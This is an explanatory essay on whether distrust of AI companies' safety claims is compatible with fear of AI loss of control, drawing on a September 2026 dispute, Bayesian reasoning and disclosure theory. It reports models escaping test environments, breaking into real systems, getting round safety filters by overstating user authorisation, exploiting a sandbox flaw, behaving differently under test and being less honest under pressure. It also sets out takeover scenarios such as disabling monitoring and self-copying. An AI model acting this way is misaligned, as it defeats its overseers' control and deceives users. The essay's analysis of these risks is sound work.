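# Whether distrust of AI developers' safety claims is compatible with concern about AI loss of control

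## Background: safety claims, loss of control and the dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 a public dispute broke out in the United States over whether to believe AI companies when they warn that their own technology is dangerous. It began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with a post on X. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of the post within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According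 to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

On the morning of Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) endorsed the call an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. That night David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape rules in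 its own interest. Three days later Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that swift oversight was unlikely because few people trusted the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them.

### What the developers publish, and who can check it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety claim is any public statement by such a company about the danger or safety of its systems, or about its own safety conduct. Some safety claims are warnings that AI systems are or may become dangerous, and Sacks was attacking those. Others are assurances that a system or practice is safe enough, or promises about what the developer will do, such as pausing if a model reaches some threshold of danger. Coxon criticized the companies' conduct. He called their safety work inadequate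 to the pressure they work under, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out.

Developers make their promises mostly in safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. A typical framework names a capability, sets a threshold for it and specifies what the developer will do if a model crosses it, such as tightening limits on who may use the model. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and the responses they require. There is still little evidence that they reduce risk in practice.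 Developers can also rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its policy in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

Developers also publish reports alongside new models, with the results of pre-release tests. A single report can contain both a warning and an assurance. In 2025, several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them anyway with additional safeguards. Readers of those reports had to take the companies' word on both the danger and the adequacy of the safeguards, and could believe one claim without the other.

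Developers also disclose incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). The best known of these incidents was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies said they were pausing some tests while they added monitoring. Outsiders have some reason to believe such announcements because they embarrass the company, but the company still chooses much of what to include.

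Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never becomes public. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security and the protection of trade secrets. Universities and small institutes cannot afford to repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and on the trend up to early 2026 the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Companies also keep their strongest systems in-house for a while. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The public had to rely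 on OpenAI's account of what that model might do.

Outside review does not settle whether developers' safety claims are reliable either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* observed that in many cases the companies have paid the organisations that review their models and have hired away the reviewers' staff. Even scrupulous reviewers and developers may give false assurances in good faith. It has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

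Warnings about the future are even harder to verify than promises, which people can at least check against what the company later does. Hubinger's 10% can't be checked this way. The Next Web stressed that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. A probability for an event without precedent is also not a measurement. Axios thought it reckless to ignore the three Anthropic researchers who had spoken out, but told readers that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

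### What loss of control means

Fear that AI systems will escape human control underlies much of this. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, but its second condition is "no clear path to regaining control". Each definition's second condition excludes a program that misbehaves only until someone switches it off.

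People can lose control of AI systems in two ways. In the active form, AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them, for instance by disabling monitoring or copying themselves to other computers. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, even though no system has resisted or deceived them. The Singapore document counts both as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues focus on the active form, as does most of the September 2026 dispute.

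Bengio and colleagues hold that an active loss of control requires three conditions. AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, including long-range planning and the ability to evade oversight, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage. The propensity could come from a person who instructs a system to escape, but the more common worry is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone wanting it. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin.

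Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

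In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at a level that would enable loss of control. That assessment predates the summer's break-ins and the sharp acceleration in AI progress that Amodei dates to the same summer. In September Amodei gave the example of a swarm of misaligned agents that takes over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might become possible within 6 to 12 months and could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. It would fit the definition of loss of control if nobody was directing the swarm and clearing it from the machines proved extremely costly or impossible. Because this warning comes from the head of a frontier developer, it is also the kind of statement that the critics refuse to take on trust.

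Three other dangers often travel under the same name.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. Safeguards may have failed, but the system does what its user wants, so the person misusing it is in control.

An ordinary malfunction is harm that nobody intends and that people can correct once they notice it. For example, chatbots have put non-existent precedents into legal briefs. This embarrasses the lawyer, but the court can strike the citation and no AI system obstructs the correction. Malfunction and loss of control differ in degree, because a misaligned agent is also malfunctioning in a sense. The difference is how readily people can stop the system and put things right.

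Control by a few people is close to the opposite of loss of control. If the leaders of one company alone commanded the most capable AI systems, which obeyed them perfectly, and used them to dominate competitors or a government, the systems would still be under human control, but everyone else would have lost their say. The investor Gavin Baker had this in mind when he wrote on 13 September, in a post that Olson quotes, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". Somebody who distrusts AI companies may well fear this outcome more than a rogue AI, and may suspect that measures against rogue AI will concentrate control in this way.

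The word "doom", which filled the headlines that week, covers several of these at once, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained. Hubinger's 10% figure has the same ambiguity. It concerns extinction, so it is not an estimate of the probability of loss of control. Extinction might follow from a loss of control, but it might also follow from a pathogen that a person designed with AI and released on purpose. A loss of control could also be disastrous and still leave most people alive.

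### Two positions and three questions

Distrust here means expecting that a party will not meet a commitment, such as speaking truthfully or keeping a promise. Many people distrust AI companies in this sense, and many fear loss of control over AI. They disagree about how the two attitudes relate.

Some hold that people who distrust AI companies should not adopt their fears about loss of control, because the companies are a main source of the warnings, outsiders cannot verify those warnings, and the companies may profit from being believed. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* summarised a long-standing suspicion that executives talk about existential risk to advertise how capable their products are and to present themselves as the best stewards of the technology. The timing in September added to the suspicion, as Anthropic was weeks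 away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

Others hold that distrust of the companies strengthens the fear of losing control, because control depends on how the companies behave. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He found this hopeful because careful developers can reduce the danger. A reader who doubts that developers will be careful can accept the same premise and become more worried. Coxon reasoned similarly, telling Axios that he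 had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

The participants in the dispute do not all fit into these two groups. Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but still opposed what he saw coming. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written the day after Coxon resigned, rejected the extinction claim outright because he did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. But he also accused the companies of recklessly giving more power to agents that run for days, unsupervised, with hacking tools, and suggested that Congress step in. Coxon, who believed the extinction warning, also wanted action.

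Whether the two attitudes are compatible therefore depends on what "compatible" means. In one sense, they are compatible if both could be correct at the same time, which requires only that developers could fail to keep their commitments while AI systems might also escape control. Meeting this requirement would not show that either attitude is reasonable.

Two claims can be consistent even when one is evidence against the other. A clear sky at breakfast is evidence against rain at noon, but doesn't rule it out. So even if distrust of developers is consistent with concern about loss of control, it may or may not support that concern. It supports the concern if loss of control is more likely to be a serious danger given that developers are unreliable than given that they are reliable. It weakens the concern if the danger is less likely given that they are unreliable, and has no bearing on it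 if the two probabilities are equal. The answer may depend on what "unreliable" means, since a company that exaggerates its warnings and a company that breaks its promises are both unreliable, but could shift the probability in opposite directions.

The remaining practical question is whether distrust of developers and fear of losing control of AI call for the same policies. Two people can agree on every fact above and still want different laws. Someone worried mainly about the companies' power may welcome open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while someone worried mainly about loss of control may object that nobody can recall these models once they are released.

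## What distrusting a safety claim implies about danger

Some people distrust AI companies because they think the warnings are marketing, others because they think the tests miss dangerous behaviour or that the companies will break their promises when a rival releases a new model. These doubts have different implications for whether AI is dangerous. Someone who stops believing a company's statement should worry more than before if it was an assurance and less if it was a warning. They have not learned that the statement was false, though, and how much their worry should change depends on how the company decides what to say.

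### Five kinds of statement

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and contains an assurance, a promise and many research findings.

Anthropic's assurance is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low". The company was conceding that things had got worse, but it released the model on that judgement. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because its summary had "low" where a later section had "very low". In late July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still put Fable 5 at "very low". By September the company had settled on "low", citing the uncertainty that followed the summer's incidents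 in cybersecurity tests. An assurance also covers only the dangers it names. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered only a few especially prominent catastrophic risks, so even a reader who believed all of it would have learned nothing from it about the others.

In the September card, Anthropic promises to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish what it finds. Unlike the other statements, this is one the company can make come true.

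A reader can accept Anthropic's findings about what was observed in Mythos 5.1 and still reject the verdict of "low" that Anthropic drew from them. Through monitoring, Anthropic caught the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

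OpenAI quotes a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". He mentioned the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. On the same page, OpenAI advises countries to adopt compatible approaches to measuring capabilities, preserving human control, and deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

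Policy advice usually rests on a safety claim, though it is not strictly one itself because it concerns what other people should do. It is also the kind of statement that requires the least trust. A reader can weigh OpenAI's reasons for common international standards whether or not OpenAI is sincere. The reader needs to trust OpenAI only where the advice depends on facts that OpenAI alone knows.

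### What it takes to distrust a company

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that distrusting people involves more than not relying on them. In her definition, quoted in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it but not rely on her to meet it. Hawley gives the example of two armed strangers who meet by chance in the desert of the Wild West. Because neither has promised, even tacitly, to respect the other's life, a stranger who shoots shows many vices but not untrustworthiness.

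By the same reasoning, a company that never committed to stopping at some level of capability does not betray anyone's trust by continuing, even if continuing is reckless. Hawley also counted commitments that are implicit or come with a role, so a company that publishes test results is committed to reporting them truthfully, whether or not it says so. But a reader who sets aside Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate because nobody can know such a number does not thereby distrust Hubinger. He owed the public his honest opinion, and the reader may well think he gave it.

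Hawley also held that trustworthy people do not commit to more than they will do. By this standard, an AI company can become more trustworthy by promising less, without becoming any safer. When Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its safety framework, the public had one fewer promise to distrust but no less reason to fear the models. Writing later in *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) described promising too little as a vice of over-caution, found in people who only ever offer to try to meet a deadline.

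*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* raises an objection to her definition. Hilary knows that an online retailer will deliver a present by Christmas, as promised, but she buys from a local shop to support it. She does not rely on the retailer, but she does not distrust it either. The proposed repair adds that the person must decline to rely on the other party because of reservations about whether that party can be relied on. This matters for AI policy because a legislator can want outsiders to test every company's models without distrusting any particular company. She may simply want the same rule for all companies, however careful they are. Distrust, as defined earlier, is a strong form of the reservations that the repair requires.

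On an older account, from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas merely relying on them can mean depending on their habits, fears or greed. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. Shoppers who no longer trust a shopkeeper may still buy his food because they expect him to guard against poisoners to protect his profits. Likewise, someone who thinks OpenAI is indifferent to the public may still expect it to prevent break-ins that would drive away customers. That expectation is sound only to the extent that the profitable choice is also the safe one.

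Baier also treated trust as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another with something the first party values. People can therefore trust a developer with their data but not with the decision to release a dangerous model, or trust its test results but not its plans.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Hawley rejected the idea that motives or good will separate trust from reliance. Most of the philosophical literature deals with trust between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Hawley's account, which is based on commitments, is easier to apply to companies than accounts based on good will, because it is hard to say whose good will counts as a corporation's and easier to find its written commitments.

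Polls on whether people trust AI companies do not help much here. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, illustrated the general point with a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Someone who did not trust journalists in general might still have excellent reasons to believe a particular one. O'Neill argued that people usually need to judge whether a specific claim or commitment deserves trust, given the evidence of the speaker's honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust both do harm. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him too much, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine were too mistrustful and exposed their own and other people's children to measles. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* O'Neill therefore rejected the aim of more trust in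 favour of trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

A person might doubt an AI company's sincerity, its competence, or its reliability under commercial pressure. An insincere company does not believe what it says. A company that lacks competence believes what it says but cannot tell whether it is right, perhaps because its models recognise tests and behave better in them. An unreliable company means its promise when it makes it but breaks it when a rival releases something better. Hawley gives similar examples of untrustworthy people: a schemer, a man who overestimates his abilities, and a kind woman who misses deadlines because she cannot refuse requests. She thought that many people fail through overconfidence or an inability to say no much more often than through deliberate deceit.

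In the September dispute, David Sacks doubted the companies' sincerity when he accused them of regulatory capture, while Jacob Coxon, who worried about cut corners, doubted their reliability under pressure. A reader who agrees with Coxon has lost some confidence in the companies' promises and in the care behind their assurances, but has no reason from this to think their warnings are false.

### Disbelieving a statement and believing its opposite

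Distrusting a company is logically consistent with fearing its AI system, since a dishonest company can build a dangerous system. It can also build a safe one, so logic alone does not favour fear over calm.

It is a mistake to treat disbelief in a statement as belief in its opposite. A driver who learns that her fuel gauge is stuck at "empty" does not conclude that the tank is full. She has to go by what she remembers of her last stop for petrol. If one AI company called a model dangerous and another called it safe, a listener who believed the reverse of everything AI companies said would have to believe that it was both. The parents in O'Neill's example went beyond doubting an assurance and came to believe that the vaccine was more dangerous than measles. That belief required evidence about the vaccine, which a low opinion of doctors could not provide.

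A listener who doesn't believe a company's safety claims must therefore judge the danger from whatever other evidence he has. This can still change his mind a lot if he had relied heavily on the company.

### How far a statement should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, gives the size of the change. In an illustrative example with made-up figures, other evidence suggests a 20% chance that a company's new system is dangerous. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe.

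Suppose next that the company issues a warning with probability 0.6 if a system is dangerous and 0.3 if it is safe. It will then issue warnings for 120 of the dangerous systems and 240 of the safe ones, so 33% of its 360 warnings will concern dangerous systems. A listener who hears a warning should therefore raise the estimate of danger from 20% to 33%, even though two-thirds of the company's warnings are false alarms.

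The general rule is simplest in odds:

*odds of danger after the statement = odds before × (probability of the statement if dangerous ÷ probability of the statement if safe)*

The odds that the system was dangerous were 1 to 4 before the warning. The warning is twice as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, so the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. The change in the odds depends on the ratio between the probabilities of a warning in those two cases, so how often the company warns overall does not matter by itself.

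If the company is equally likely to warn whether or not a system is dangerous, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. With a probability of 0.6 in both cases, it would warn about 120 dangerous systems and 480 safe ones, so 20% of the systems it warned about would be dangerous. This condition holds for a cynical company that warns about everything for publicity, and for a sincere company that cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Extreme doubt about either the company's sincerity or its competence therefore leaves the estimate unchanged.

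Those who say that distrust undercuts fear of AI are partly right. Someone who raised their estimate of the risk from 20% to 33% because of a company's warning, then learned that the company would have issued it regardless of the risk, should return to 20%. If the 20% was itself based partly on the company's earlier warnings, it should also fall, to whatever the independent evidence supports. But the discounted warning is not evidence of safety, so it gives no reason to go lower than that.

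A warning lowers the estimate below 20% only if the company warns more often when its systems are safe than when they are dangerous. If it warns about 30% of 200 dangerous systems and 60% of 800 safe ones, 60 of its 540 warnings are about dangerous systems, or 11%. A company might behave this way if it hinted at frightening capabilities when its product was disappointing and kept quiet when it found something that would attract regulators. But a sceptic needs reason to think that the company warns less often when the danger is real, and a motive to exaggerate does not provide one. If a company exaggerates freely, warning about 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones, its warning still raises the estimate, to 27%.

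People who react to a warning by feeling safer are not necessarily irrational. Similarly, negative information about a political candidate sometimes makes supporters like the candidate more. Psychologists have attributed this to motivated reasoning, but *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which it can also arise in a model of rational decision-making. Whether the reaction is rational depends on what the listener believes about the source, and that belief needs its own evidence.

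The same arithmetic applies to assurances. Suppose the company gives one with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.7 if it is dangerous. Out of 800 safe systems and 200 dangerous ones, it then reassures the public about 720 safe systems and 140 dangerous ones, so 16% of the systems it calls safe are dangerous. The assurance lowers the estimate of danger by less than four percentage points, because the company would probably have given it in either case. A missing assurance changes the estimate much more. The company withholds it for 80 safe systems and 60 dangerous ones, so a listener who notices the omission should raise the estimate to 43%.

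| How the company behaves | Probability of the statement if dangerous | Probability if safe | Estimate after the statement | Estimate after its absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns more about dangerous systems | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Warns regardless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Warns more about safe systems | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% | 30% |
| Reassures slightly more about safe systems | 0.7 | 0.9 | 16% | 43% |

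In each row the two estimates lie on opposite sides of 20%, or both equal it. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* uses car advertisements to explain why this must be so. A viewer can reasonably think better of a car because its maker chose to show him an advertisement only if he would have thought worse of it otherwise. Someone whose fear rises with every warning but never falls without one is making a mistake, as is someone whose fear only ever falls.

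How much a repeated warning adds depends on whether it is independent of the earlier ones. Two independent warnings, each twice as likely if the system is dangerous, would raise the odds of danger from 1:4 to 1:1. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if each had reached that view separately and from private information. To the extent that they were following one another, or share the same commercial interest, the later endorsements added little to the first.

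In the example, a company's character affects only what the company says. But a careless company may also be more likely to build a dangerous system, which would change the 20% used at the start of the calculation.

### What interested speakers can credibly say

The probabilities in the example depend on what a company stands to gain by speaking. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much an audience can learn from a speaker with a stake in the outcome, and the amount depends on whether the audience can check the statement.

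When a claim can't be verified and lying carries no penalty, economists call it cheap talk. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows something that a listener does not, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker can't credibly convey everything he knows. He divides the range of possible facts into segments and in effect reveals only which segment contains the truth. The listener can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

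Suppose, for example, that a system's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the public wants precautions that match it exactly. The company knows the number and wants precautions 0.1 lower. It can't credibly report the exact figure, because if the public believed such reports, the company would gain by reporting 0.1 less than the truth. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the public sets precautions at 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7. If it says "above", the public sets them at 0.85. A company whose system is exactly at 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. At every other value, the company does better by telling the truth. But if it wanted precautions 0.25 or more below what the public wants, even this crude answer wouldn't be credible,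 and the public would learn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a company that wants precautions 0.1 *higher* than the public does because it somehow benefits from alarm. That company can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it calls a system dangerous, listeners learn only that the danger exceeds 0.3, whereas the same word from the company that wanted less precaution would have meant more than 0.7. To interpret the word, listeners therefore need to know whether the company wants more or less precaution than the public does.

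Forecasts about future AI, general calls for caution, and overall verdicts such as "low" can fairly be called cheap talk. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, when a speaker's interests are directly opposed to the listener's, the listener learns no more from cheap talk than from babbling. AI companies' interests are not directly opposed to the public's, because a catastrophe would hurt their owners and staff too, so some of what they say can be informative.

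Developers have more reason to disclose facts that outsiders can verify. Suppose ten developers run the same safety test, each gets a different score from 1 (worst) to 10, and an independent laboratory can confirm any score they publish. If they all kept quiet, customers would assume each had scored the average, 5.5, so developers with 6 or more would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume an average of 3 for those still silent, so the developers with 4 and 5 would publish too. That would lower the silent developers' average to 2, prompting the developer with a 3 to publish, and then the one with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing.

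Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same conclusion that year in work on warranties and product quality. Slides from Duke University (2025) list the assumptions behind the result: the firm always has the information, the market knows that it does, and disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom also noted that the buyer must be able to detect that something is missing.

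AI companies meet these conditions only in some cases. If a developer has published its score on a well-known test for every previous model but omits it for the latest, readers have good reason to suspect a bad score. Comparisons between companies make such gaps easier to spot. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google, made to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. But a company's silence about a test it may never have run is much weaker evidence, and silence about a method of attack may be no evidence at all, because publishing the method could help criminals.

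Silence is also ambiguous when a company has several audiences. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) finds that saying nothing is the safest choice for a speaker who is unsure what the audience wants. If a developer's model is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, that is good news for customers who want to test their own defences and bad news for a regulator. If the developer says nothing about this ability, neither audience can simply assume the worst from its own point of view.

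Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Most people who hear about a 200-page system card are in this buyer's position. Anthropic put the sandbox incident and the model's lower honesty under pressure in the summary at the front, which counts somewhat in its favour because a salesman choosing his best facts would not have put them there.

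Most safety claims fall between talk that nobody can check and facts that nobody can fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two models as ends of a continuum, with speakers in the middle who can lie but lose something by doing so. A developer that falsified its test results would risk exposure by an employee or an outside tester and, in some places, a legal penalty. Its claims about 2030 carry hardly any such risk.

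The remaining case is advice that goes against the speaker's own bias. The political scientist Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision-maker can have good reason to seek out biased advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explained that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the decision-maker to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a general who favours every war advises against this one, the president should reconsider. Similarly, the company in the assurance example nearly always reassures, so its reassurance only lowers the estimate from 20% to 16%, while its refusal to reassure raises the estimate from 20% to more than double that. The principle applies to AI companies whenever the direction of their bias is clear. For example, admitting that a product on sale has a dangerous flaw is against the seller's interest on almost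 any view of that interest.

### A company that gains from warnings and from assurances

The direction of the bias is often unclear, because a developer may gain from warnings as well as from assurances. It sells more if customers think its current model is safe. Critics say it also gains influence or investment if people think AI in general will soon be dangerous. Whether warnings benefit developers is disputed, but if they do, a developer has a reason to say both "AI will be dangerous" and "our model is safe" whatever the facts are.

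If the company always warns about future systems and always gives assurances about its current model, neither statement is evidence, and the estimates for both stay at 20%. A critic who discounts the warning because of the profit motive must discount the assurance for the same reason. The current model then looks more dangerous to the critic than to someone who believed the company, at 20% rather than 16%. People who distrust only the warnings are trusting the companies selectively. If they were consistent, they would rely on independent evidence for both questions.

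Sometimes both motives affect the same statement. When a developer announces that its own model can break into computers, it advertises the model's power but also invites lawsuits and regulation. If the gain and the loss roughly cancel, the company has little reason to distort the truth, and the announcement can be quite informative. In Crawford and Sobel's model, how informative it can be depends on the gap between the company's interest and the public's, and two opposed motives may leave a smaller gap than one. But outsiders seldom know how the motives balance.

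Listeners who are unsure how a company decides when to warn can still learn something from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the company warns in the informative way (0.6 if dangerous, 0.3 if safe) and that it always warns. The averages are 0.8 if dangerous and 0.65 if safe, so a warning raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 24%. Suspicion removes most of the warning's force, but not all of it. If the listener instead splits the odds evenly between the informative company and the perverse one that warns more when systems are safe, the two cancel exactly and the estimate stays at 20%. With these figures, a warning should reassure people only if they think the perverse company is more likely than the informative one. Few critics of the industry have argued that. They usually charge that companies warn too much, not that they warn more when systems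 are safe.

Statements that serve neither motive deserve the most weight. For example, Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models makes the product less attractive and does little to make AI seem terrifyingly powerful. The change from "very low" to "low" is weaker evidence than it looks. It went against Anthropic's interest in selling the model, but it came after the company had disclosed break-ins by its own models, when "very low" would have been hard to defend.

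A developer's actions can be better evidence of what it believes than its statements, because acting often requires it to give something up. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was strengthening its safeguards during the pause. A developer in a race loses time by pausing, so it is more likely to pause if it believes that something is wrong. It might also pause to repair its reputation after an embarrassing incident, particularly if the delay is short and its computers can do other work. That explanation becomes less plausible the longer the pause lasts and the more computers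 sit idle.

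## The argument that warnings of danger are marketing or lobbying

David Sacks called the slowdown proposal of September 2026 a bid for regulatory capture, repeating a charge he had made the year before. On 14 October 2025, as the White House's chief adviser on AI, he wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

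Sacks wants less regulation of AI, but critics who want more regulation make a similar accusation. Their shared argument has three premises: AI companies profit when people believe AI is dangerous; the companies issue warnings because of that profit, and would do so whether or not the danger was real; and most public concern about AI comes from those warnings. If all three are true, anyone who distrusts the companies should discount the concern.

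### What the companies might gain

The simplest version of the argument is that warnings advertise how powerful a product is. Newport called this "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagined Ford publishing a slick white paper about its fear that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and pleading that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He considered this equivalent to Anthropic's report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, wrote in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that such warnings appeal to investors because a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Ng added that fear attracts attention easily and lets a company offer its own product as the safe one.

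Sacks is more concerned with regulation. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his charge that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-weight models. Ng also wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors.

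Other critics think the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer every unwelcome finding by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies instead fill the debate with future risks, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute made both this complaint and the one about advertising. In 2023, after more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Heidy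 Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has faulted Anthropic for concentrating on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

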